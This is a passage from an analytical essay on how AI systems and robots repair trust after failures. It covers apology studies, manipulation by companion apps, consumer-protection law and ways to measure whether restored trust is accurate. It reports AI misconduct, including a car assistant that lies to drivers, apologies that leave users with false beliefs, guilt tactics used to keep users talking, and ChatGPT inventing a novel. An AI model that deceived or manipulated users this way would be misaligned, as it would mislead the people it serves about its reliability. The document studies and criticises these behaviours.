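The evidence most often relevant to this charge comes from students. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university, containing 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o to sort the messages into 42 types, then used the number of each type in a student's week to predict how much that student would use ChatGPT the following week.

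Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of the number of interactions the following week. With the other types held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in apologies was associated with about 31 more interactions, compared with about 18 for applying a theory to a problem and about 9 for editing or improving writing. Ammari and colleagues call the effect "repair gratification", the satisfaction of having a broken exchange put right, and conclude that an apology is worth more than a correct first answer.

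The result is a correlation, and it could have arisen without apologies bringing anyone back. A student with a three-week programming project might complain about ChatGPT's many mistakes in the first week, receive apologies, and return in the second week because the project isn't finished. Apologies were measured a week before use, so the later use can't have caused them, but a project could have caused both, as the researchers acknowledge. Students also differed greatly in how much they used ChatGPT. Someone who uses it constantly will receive more apologies and come back more often every week, and the statistical model, as described, doesn't compare each student only with themselves.

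The count also combines apologies that came with a working fix and apologies that did not. In one exchange, ChatGPT marked three of four statements as true and then gave the total as two. When the student objected, it apologised and corrected the number. In another, 91 turns long, it apologised in fifteen turns without producing code that worked, and the student gave up. The second conversation adds far more apologies to the count than the first, so the researchers warn against treating the number of apologies as a design target.

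A second model, of how long students kept using ChatGPT, gives more reason for caution. Apologies weren't a significant predictor, but wrong or inconsistent answers were significantly associated with a 99 per cent lower risk of leaving at any given time. This is probably because students who stayed longer had time to see more of everything, rather than because bad answers kept them using the chatbot. The model also had 23 predictors for 36 students, and "leaving" only meant the last message in the history they had donated.

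A company could still act on the correlation. Statements in which ChatGPT admitted a limitation, such as having no access to current events, predicted about 12 fewer interactions the following week, a slightly larger drop than wrong or inconsistent answers predicted. A product team that took these numbers at face value would have its chatbot attempt everything and apologise afterwards, which is the opposite of what trust dampening requires. Ammari and colleagues say that continued use is valuable only as far as it supports learning and well-being, and that they aren't recommending it as a retention metric.

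### Do companies tune these messages?

There is little direct evidence that AI companies word their chatbots' apologies to retain users. No AI company appears to have published a test of how an apology's wording affects retention. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement. Their answers might show whether any of them runs such tests.

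The closest public example is an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers who had experienced a late ride, described in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho, List and Muir, 2019). Uber sent customers different apologies, or none, and the researchers tracked what they spent afterwards. Customers who received a coupon spent more than those who received only an apology. Some apologies, especially repeated ones and ones that promised to do better, led to less spending than no apology.

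This shows that a large company was willing and able to test how apologies affected revenue. It is also somewhat reassuring that customers seem to have punished empty promises. But Uber's customers could easily see whether the next car was late. People who ask a chatbot about tax law may never learn that its next answer was wrong too, so a false reassurance could keep working on them.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something, and in experiments these tactics kept people talking longer. This evidence bears only indirectly on trust repair, because the replies followed a goodbye rather than a machine failure. It is also unclear from the replies whether anyone tuned them, since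 models can pick up such behaviour in training without any designer intending it.

### An apology that hides a lie

A rule that every repair message must be true would stop denials and false promises but not all manipulation, as *Lying About Lying* (2023) shows. In this experiment, Rogers, Webber and Howard had 341 people drive a friend whose life was in danger to hospital in an online simulation. The car's assistant falsely said there were police ahead. When the drivers arrived and learned that there had been no police, the assistant responded in one of five ways: it said only "I am sorry", admitted the deception and apologised, begged forgiveness with more emotion, explained that it had lied to stop them from driving recklessly, or offered no apology.

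None of the responses fully restored trust, but the bare "I am sorry" restored the most. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to assume that a robot that says something false has malfunctioned. The short apology does not correct this assumption, whereas the fuller ones reveal that the assistant lied. Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one that explained it worked best.

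"I am sorry" contains no false statement, yet it restored trust by leaving people with a false belief. That belief affects what they do next, because a faulty sensor can be repaired, while an assistant that lies for its passengers' own good may lie again whenever a lie seems likely to help them. The short apology is open to objection on all three accounts if the designer chose it because it leaves people with this belief. It isn't guided by the driver's reasons, it deceives by omission, and it works only while the driver doesn't understand how.

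Concealment doesn't always help. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. They were more likely to retaliate when the breach appeared to be one of integrity and the robot then denied it. These players could see what the robot had done, while the drivers had no independent way to tell a lie from a malfunction.

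### The case for honest repair

Defenders of repair can accept every objection to lies and tested wordings and still deny that repair is inherently manipulative. When ChatGPT told the student that three statements were true, not two, it gave a reason to accept the new answer, and the student could check it by counting. This is ordinary persuasion, and adding "I apologise for the error" doesn't make it manipulation.

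People also seem to want an acknowledgement. The student in that exchange answered "okay thank you" and moved on, and participants in Sen and Lee's experiment thought better of the chatbot that corrected itself. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is often harmless, because people constantly use non-rational means to put each other at ease. A machine that apologises for mishearing a name could be doing the same. But people can want an apology without wanting one that somebody has optimised to prevent cancellations, and no one has asked users whether they want that kind.

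A system that never attempts repair can also mislead, because it can leave users with false beliefs it has given them. One student in the ChatGPT study wanted recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT recommended a novel it had made up, *Floodlight*, with a detailed plot and a publication date of January 2022. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries, according to *Learning to Live with AI* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same conversations. The student asked one more, unrelated question and left. Without a correction, the student could have gone looking for the book.

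Defenders sometimes go further and argue that no wording is neutral, so a company might as well choose the wording that works best. People make a similar argument about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. For example, a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a passenger on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a company that can't avoid influencing its users still shouldn't choose a message because it exploits them.

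Supporters of restoring use can also reply that manipulation leaves the worker better off if the robot is good and the worker has wrongly given up on it. Most philosophers would accept that this counts in favour of the manipulation, but many would say that it can still be wrong, particularly if an honest method was available. An honest method was available in the delivery experiment, where a long explanation was more than twice as likely to restore low trust as an apology with a promise.

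Susser and colleagues point out that once people know about a hidden influence, they can take it into account like any other. A provider could therefore test a message by asking whether it would still work if the user knew why the system had sent it. A message that mentions the smudge because it caused the error would easily pass, but an apology sent because people who read it cancel less often probably wouldn't.

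### Which laws apply

Few laws deal with repair messages specifically, and most reach false statements more easily than empty apologies.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Distortion can be either the aim or the effect, so a company can't escape the ban simply by saying it didn't mean to change anyone's decision. Another clause protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. The harm requirement probably excludes most repair messages. A subscriber who stays for another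 month because a chatbot apologised has lost very little, but a medical assistant that falsely denied a dosing error could cause significant harm.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act looks better suited to dark patterns. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, and it doesn't require significant harm. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. A standalone chatbot that talks with users privately doesn't obviously qualify, and a warehouse robot doesn't qualify. The article also doesn't apply to practices covered by the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices. That law forbids companies from misleading consumers in ways likely to change their decisions about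 a product, including whether to keep it. Telling a customer that a fault is fixed when it isn't could break that rule.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Commission considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Investigators can check the claim "We have fixed this", but they can check "I'm sorry" only if the words around it imply that somebody has dealt with the problem. OpenClaw's "It won't happen again" is a claim about the future, and it is unclear who would be legally responsible for it.

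New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. They mainly require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither regulates apologies. SB 243 also exempts bots used only for customer service, which probably apologise more often than most. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging increased engagement, but legislators removed this. Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine may make its apologies less convincing, but users still won't know whether anyone has fixed the fault.

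## How to measure whether repaired trust is accurate

If an experiment finds that people trust a robot more after it apologises, the result fits all four views of trust repair, because it measures a change in the users and not the robot. Supporters of restoring use will call it a success. People who see repair as manipulation will reply that successful manipulation would produce the same score. Those who want trust to match reliability can't tell whether the result is good until they know how well the robot works. Critics of machine remorse can accept it too, since they never denied that empty apologies affect people.

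Experiments can test whether people judge a machine more accurately after trust repair, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer. Measurement can't settle whether a robot can be sorry or when a company may use social pressure.

### One apology, two systems

Take a user who answers 75 per cent of questions correctly alone. One system is right 90 per cent of the time and another is right 60 per cent of the time. Each has recently failed, so the user takes its answer in only half of cases. An apology raises this to 80 per cent. If the user can't tell which answers are wrong, reliance doesn't depend on the case, and:

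accuracy = reliance × system's accuracy + (1 − reliance) × user's accuracy

| | System right 90% of the time | System right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the apology (50% reliance) | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| After the apology (80% reliance) | 87% | 63% |
| Change | +4.5 points | −4.5 points |

An experimenter who recorded only reliance would see the same 30-point rise in both cases. The rise changes overall accuracy by 30% of the difference between the system's accuracy and the user's. Accuracy therefore increases by 4.5 percentage points when the system is 15 points more accurate than the user, and decreases by 4.5 when it is 15 points less accurate.

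Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when nobody can detect a system's errors, people should always rely on it if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse. So even after the apology, the user relies too little on the better system.

Users often notice something about individual cases, and then how much they rely on the system no longer determines their accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the user and the weaker system make their errors independently. Both will be wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A user who always chose the correct answer when the two disagreed would score 90 per cent. A system that is less accurate than its user can therefore help if the user follows it in the right cases.

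### The gap between trust and reliability

The most direct measure of calibration is a subtraction:

trust gap = how often the user thinks the system is right − how often it is right

Users overtrust a system when they estimate its accuracy as higher than it is, and undertrust it when they estimate it as lower. Experimenters can get this estimate by asking users how many of the system's next 20 answers will be correct. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses people's estimates of accuracy as an indirect measure of trust.

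Scores from ordinary trust questionnaires can't be compared with a machine's actual reliability, because nobody knows how reliable a machine must be to deserve a 5.6 out of 7. These questionnaires also mix different beliefs. The one printed in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asks whether an AI fact-checker is competent, whether it is honest, and whether its developers had good intentions. An apology could raise the total score by improving the answers about honesty and intentions, even if the user still expects as many errors as before.

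The average gap between users' estimates of a system's accuracy and its actual accuracy can hide large errors. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, and half its users estimate 60 per cent while the other half estimate 100, the average gap is zero but every user is wrong by 20 points. Researchers should therefore also report the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction.

The gap can't distinguish warranted trust from luck. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust suggests a second measure:

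responsiveness = difference in trust between two groups ÷ difference in reliability between their systems

Suppose one group's system is right 90 per cent of the time and the other's 60 per cent, and the groups estimate 85 and 70 per cent. Responsiveness is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference in reliability, which is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that trust changes as much as reliability does. Warranted trust can still be miscalibrated, so responsiveness can't replace the gap between estimated and actual reliability. Neither measure shows whether users know which answers to doubt.

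### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

Studies of AI advice usually look at single decisions:

- over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

In the worked example, the apology raises over-reliance from 50 to 80 per cent and lowers under-reliance from 50 to 20 per cent with both systems. The experimenter therefore can't tell from these two rates alone which user benefited. The experimenter also needs to know how often each system is right and how well the user does alone.

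The rates can even mislead about whether a user relies on the system too much or too little. After the apology, the user of the better system gets 13 answers in 100 wrong, eight from following wrong advice and five from the user's own mistakes. Over-reliance seems to be the main problem, yet the user would make fewer errors by following the system every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published research. Teams of people and AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on it too little, but most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice.

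Many researchers also calculate the rates from final answers alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes someone who has the wrong answer before seeing the AI's equally wrong advice, and keeps that answer. The traditional count treats this as over-reliance, although the advice didn't change the person's answer.

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by asking people for an answer before they see the advice. They then count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

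- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best score. They measure whether advice changed people's minds, but not how often each kind of case arises. If errors are independent and each question has two answers, the better system corrects its user in up to 22.5 cases per hundred and misleads them in up to 7.5. For the weaker system, the figures are 15 and 30. A message that raised RAIR by ten points and lowered RSR by ten points would therefore gain a net 1.5 correct answers per hundred with the better system and lose 1.5 with the weaker one.

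### Willingness to follow advice and ability to judge it

A high score on one of these measures can come from a general habit. People who never change their minds have a perfect RSR, and people who always follow the AI have a perfect RAIR.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Without explanations, participants kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements where the AI was wrong (RSR) and switched to the AI's answer in 30 per cent of those where it was right (RAIR). The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (28 per cent), so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong and mostly stuck to their own answers.

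Signal detection theory separates the two things. Let *F*<sub>right</sub> be how often someone follows right advice and *F*<sub>wrong</sub> how often they follow wrong advice. The function *z* converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. Then:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*F*<sub>right</sub>) − *z*(*F*<sub>wrong</sub>)
- bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*F*<sub>right</sub>) + *z*(*F*<sub>wrong</sub>)]

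Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and it is zero for someone who follows both equally often. Bias is the general tendency to follow or reject advice, and a negative value means a tendency to follow. In the worked example, the apology moves bias from 0 to −0.84 and leaves sensitivity at zero. In the hotel experiment, people who saw explanations followed right advice 39 per cent of the time and wrong advice 31 per cent. The group averages give them a sensitivity of about 0.23, a small improvement on about 0.04 without explanations. Trust did not rise, with average ratings of 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

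A score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can hide a change in bias. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

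A designer can't use sensitivity to decide how much people should rely on a system. Someone with no sensitivity should still follow the system that is right 90 per cent of the time and ignore the one that is right 60 per cent. Estimating sensitivity also requires many decisions per person. If someone receives four pieces of correct advice and follows them all, their rate is 100 per cent and *z* is infinite, so the researcher has to adjust the rate or pool several people's answers.

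### How much each kind of mistake costs

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then calculate four scores, which can be accuracy, money or any other payoff:

- *B* is what people actually achieve.
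- *R*<sub>∅</sub> is the score from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following oneself.
- *R* is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses between the AI's answer and the person's own in each case.
- *R*<sup>m</sup> is the best score possible for someone who relies on the AI as often as people actually do but chooses the cases perfectly.

Guo and colleagues call *R* − *R*<sup>m</sup> the reliance loss, which comes from relying too much or too little, and *R*<sup>m</sup> − *B* the discrimination loss, which comes from relying in the wrong cases. They divide both by *R* − *R*<sub>∅</sub>, the most anyone could gain by deciding case by case whether to rely.

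Suppose 80 of every 100 photographs are clear and the rest are blurred. The system that is right 90 per cent of the time is right about all the clear ones and half the blurred ones. The user is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds and chooses at random which cases to leave to the system. The ideal decision-maker would use the system only for clear photographs and score 95 per cent. Guo and colleagues count only disagreements, but for simplicity the table includes all cases and leaves out the division.

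| | Before the apology | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Cases given to the system | 50% | 80% |
| Ideal score (*R*) | 95% | 95% |
| Best score at that level of reliance (*R*<sup>m</sup>) | 87.5% | 95% |
| Actual score (*B*) | 82.5% | 87% |
| Reliance loss | 7.5 points | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 5 points | 8 points |

After the apology, the user relies on the system exactly as often as they should, but still gets 8 answers in 100 wrong that they could have got right. A warning about blurred photographs could help the user avoid those errors, but another apology can't.

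Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did rely on it more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. They fell short of the ideal mostly because they accepted the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even ideally combining their judgements with the AI's would hardly have beaten the AI alone. Testing a repair message on a system like that would reveal very little about whether the message improved people's judgement.

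The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. If researchers treat the outcomes they happened to observe as fully predictable, they set the ideal too high. Guo and colleagues therefore check their results by grouping similar cases, which gives a cautious lower estimate. In the original worked example, where nobody can detect the errors, choosing case by case gains nothing, so *R* − *R*<sub>∅</sub> is zero and researchers have to report the losses without dividing them by this difference. The framework also doesn't show why people rely on a system, so zero loss with one system could result from a message that happened to produce the right amount of reliance.

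### Why questionnaires aren't enough

How much people say they trust an AI only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to judge which students would drop out. An AI gave advice on 15 students and was wrong about four of them. Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 both with how often people agreed with the AI and with how often they switched to its answer, so differences in reported trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in each. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much.

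This comparison is between people, so it doesn't show that raising one person's trust would leave their behaviour unchanged. But it is a good reason not to treat a questionnaire result as a finding about use. Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of trust on its own, as Spillner and colleagues note, because someone whose own guesses match the AI's will often agree with it without being influenced.

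Measuring behaviour can change it. In one study, half the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, as RAIR and RSR require. They followed wrong advice more often than those who saw the advice immediately, although earlier research had suggested that answering first would make people more critical. Asking about trust might also affect what people do next, which Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) set out to test. An experiment on repair could guard against both problems by showing some participants the advice immediately and giving some no questionnaire until the end.

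The timing of questions also matters. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that questionnaires given after a session may miss changes in trust during it. A person could lose trust at a failure, regain it after an apology and lose it again at the next error, and a single score at the end would not show these changes. Ding and colleagues asked for ratings at each step in their chatbot testbed, but their log records a person's reaction to an event under the following step. Researchers who compare trust and reliability within the same record would therefore match each event with an opinion formed before it.

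### What studies of trust repair have measured

In their review of 22 robot studies, Esterwood and Robert sorted the outcomes into four categories, and a study could appear in more than one.

| Outcome | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Trust, including behaviour such as compliance | 19 |
| Acceptance, such as attitudes and perceived usefulness | 7 |
| How humanlike the robot seemed | 3 |
| Performance, such as completion time or team results | 2 |

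The review has no category for calibration. It doesn't report how many studies measured only the level of trust, and some that recorded compliance may have data that could show more than that. But at most two studies measured whether the work went better, and compliance alone can't show this, because people can comply with a broken robot.

Even studies of trust calibration may measure only how much people trust a machine. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) tested five approaches to what they called trust calibration. A small humanoid robot acted out words for people to guess, turned mean or played against its partner, then apologised and behaved well. Among the 14 people whose sessions they could analyse, trust scores on a questionnaire fell and then rose. They did not compare the scores with the robot's reliability, so the experiment showed that they could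 change people's trust but not that the resulting trust was accurate. The robot also behaved better when it apologised, and either change could have raised the scores.

Research on AI advice has better measures but seldom follows people over time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found 22 studies since 2018 that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, after excluding studies that recorded only agreement, switching or accuracy. Thirteen of the 22 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, while ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). People who ignored the AI completely would get a perfect score in a study that reported only over-reliance. Most of the studies looked at one-off interactions, but an experiment on repair has to measure how reliance changes as a system's performance changes, which the review lists as a gap in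 the research.

### The missing experiment

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, came close to running the experiment needed to measure whether repaired trust is accurate. They had 150 people classify shapes and another 150 classify animals with an AI that was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before its accuracy recovered, the AI apologised, denied fault, promised to do better, announced an update to its model or gave no message, depending on the group. The researchers recorded whether people agreed with the AI on every item and measured trust after each stage. They also included invented shapes and obscure animals, such as the markhor, so that people couldn't agree with the AI simply because they knew the answer.

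Trust partly recovered without any message and recovered most after an update was announced. But the AI had improved in every group, so the experiment can't show what the same announcement would have done if the AI had kept failing, which is when users most need protection.

A full test would vary the repair message and the repair itself separately. After the failure, the experimenter corrects the fault for half the participants and leaves it in place for the rest. Within each half, some participants receive the message and others do not. Dzindolet's team has already compared aids that were better and worse than their users, so varying reliability is practical.

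Straight after the message, trust should be the same whether or not the fault remains, because participants have seen and heard the same things. A difference can appear at that point only if the message is informative, for example because it reports a passed test. Otherwise it has to come from what people see next, so the experiment must continue for many more trials. These invented results show what it might find if the corrected system is right 90 per cent of the time and the uncorrected one 60 per cent:

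| Message | Fault | True reliability | User's estimate at once | User's estimate after more trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corrected | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| None | Remains | 60% | 65% | 62% |
| Apology | Corrected | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Apology | Remains | 60% | 80% | 75% |

The apology shrinks the final gap from 10 points to 4 with the corrected system, but widens it from 2 points to 15 with the uncorrected one. If the experimenter had tested only the corrected system, the apology would seem to improve calibration. It makes people more trusting but also slower to notice whether anyone has fixed the fault, with responsiveness falling from 0.6 without the apology to about 0.37 with it.

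The experimenter should also record which advice people follow and pay them for correct decisions, in order to calculate sensitivity and losses for all four groups. A few extra trials won't be enough, because a system that is right 60 per cent of the time has a better than one in five chance of being right three times in a row. Many users of the uncorrected system would therefore have no reason to doubt it yet. Over ten trials, the chance of it being right nine or more times is only about one in twenty.

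One reason such experiments are rare may be that they need many participants. Detecting a difference in an apology's effect between a system whose fault has been fixed and one whose fault remains takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size with one system.

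## Whether users correct their trust by watching results

Until somebody runs that experiment, research on how people learn from a system's results gives the best idea of how long undeserved trust lasts. If users soon notice that a machine is still failing, an empty apology causes only a few errors, which supporters of restoring use could accept in order to bring people back to good machines. If users don't notice, the same apology can mislead them for years, which strengthens both the case for trust dampening and the accusation of manipulation.

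How fast users learn depends on how often the system fails and how often they find out that it failed. Suppose someone asks a system ten questions a day and it gets four wrong. A user who sees every result will find four errors on the first day, while a user who learns the truth about one answer in twenty will wait about five days to find one.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues reported four experiments on whether users correct their trust by watching results in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the water. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

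The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

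| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, on a question the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, on a question the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, on the person's surest correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, on the person's surest correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
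| 4: AI, on a question the person felt sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human, on a question the person felt sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment gives the best comparison because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Students who received feedback followed the helpful adviser far more often than the unhelpful one, but the adviser's record made no significant difference to how often the other students followed it.

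The adviser's final answer in that experiment was false in every group, so the 67 per cent who followed the helpful adviser gave up a correct answer. They had a good reason to follow it, because the adviser had just been right four times out of four, while their own confident answers had been right only twice. The feedback was accurate evidence about the adviser, but it misled them in this case.

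People did not always learn enough from feedback. In the first experiment, 61 per cent followed an adviser that they had just seen make four errors in a row. Given how unsure they were, about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Yet they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, and thought it almost equally likely that the adviser was making mistakes or following orders to mislead them. Summer Yue faced a similar uncertainty when her agent admitted breaking a rule that it had probably lost.

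People without feedback sometimes resisted false advice but did not learn to distrust the adviser in general. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, those who disagreed with the adviser accepted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent if it was always wrong. By the fifth conversation this difference had disappeared. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

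Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without feedback judge a system partly by whether it agrees with them on questions where they feel confident. That works only if their confidence is justified. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were wrong 45 per cent of the time when they felt at least 90 per cent sure of an answer to these tricky questions. The adviser also agreed with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions, which made agreement useless as a guide.

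The fourth experiment compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants. Across all conversations, people adopted the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. A good record made the AI more persuasive but made no significant difference for the human advisers, perhaps because they often argued badly even for correct answers. The AI was already persuasive in its first conversation, and in general people's reliance started high and fell when they saw errors. Chatbot designers therefore can't assume that new users need encouragement to trust a chatbot.

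The AI abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend in 8 per cent of conversations where that answer was false, but in only one of the 1,467 where it was true. A user who saw the AI abandon its answer could therefore be almost certain that the answer was wrong. GPT-5 never abandoned its answer in 702 conversations, so its users didn't get this evidence.

None of the experiments included a repair message, so they can't show whether an apology slows learning. Nobody paid participants for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The comparisons without feedback involved only students at one American university. The advisers also lied because they were instructed to, and people might respond differently to honest mistakes.

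Real systems are wrong far less often than the unhelpful adviser, so a decline in their reliability is harder to notice. If an update lowers a system's accuracy from 98 to 94 per cent, a user who checks 50 answers from the updated version still has almost a one in five chance of finding at most one error.

### What people learn from each result

Earlier research had found that seeing results affects trust more than explanations do. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would go on a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and revised their own. Those who learned what each couple had done moved further towards the AI's predictions, but their accuracy improved only slightly.

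Feedback made users' reactions to the AI's predictions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8 to 21 per cent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3 to 7 per cent. When following the AI had made a prediction worse, people trusted it less on the next couple and tended to make a larger error there.

When an AI gives only a probability, one result is weak evidence of how reliable it is. Users learn more from feedback when the result clearly shows whether the advice was right.

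People also seem to ignore many results. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67 per cent of cases, their estimate didn't change.

Keeping the same estimate after seeing a result is less stubborn than it seems. If someone's estimate of 70 per cent carries as much weight as ten earlier answers, one more success should raise it to 73 per cent and one failure should lower it to 64. Many people would round away the smaller change. Biswas and colleagues point out that people can change their minds slightly without changing the number they give. They also found that surprising results were more likely to change people's estimates.

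Repeated errors reduce what people will pay to use a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid an average of 27 cents to use an AI tool after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy tasks were not significantly more damaging than errors on hard ones, unlike in the older experiments on spotting targets.

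### Robots that keep failing

People don't always trust a physical robot less after watching it fail. In a small experiment reported in *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), people trusted a robot more after working with it, and the robot's error rate did not significantly affect the increase.

Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, studied robots that might one day care for people. Ten younger adults tried two robots in separate tasks, one that wiped shaving cream off their leg as they lay in a hospital bed and one that fed them. Nine older adults, with a median age of 83, tried only the feeding robot. Each robot worked perfectly three times, then made planned errors in three of the next six attempts. The errors ranged from leaving cream on the leg to flinging food at the participant.

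The younger adults' trust in the bathing robot fell after the first errors, then returned almost to its original level although the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed down. By the end, each robot had succeeded in six of nine attempts, so anyone judging by the whole record should have trusted it less than after three perfect attempts. Wald and colleagues don't know why trust in the bathing robot recovered, but suggest that its errors may have seemed less serious. People might also have learned that the errors didn't hurt, which would be a reason to be less afraid but not to expect fewer errors.

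The older adults' trust didn't change significantly. When asked whether the robot had performed as expected, only four of the nine mentioned an error, compared with eight of nine younger adults. Some may not have noticed the errors, in which case they couldn't have learned from them. But the groups were small, and a direct comparison of how errors affected the two groups' trust found no significant difference.

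A robot that repeats the same failure should be easier to judge, because users can learn where to look. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* tested how people respond to such repetition. Fifty-four people solved six tile puzzles with a robot that failed on three of them. The robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Some people saw the same failure three times, and others saw each failure once.

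Trust didn't differ significantly between these groups. Varied failures made the robot seem less intelligent than repeated ones did, but only after the second failure. Participants answered questions about the robot in general, so their answers might not show whether someone had learned to watch the gripper and trust the rest.

The robot's response to its failure mattered more. It either carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or named the failure, apologised and corrected any misplaced or missed piece. After placement or grasping failures, people trusted the robot more if it gave either of the last two responses than if it carried on. After freezing, its response made no significant difference to trust.

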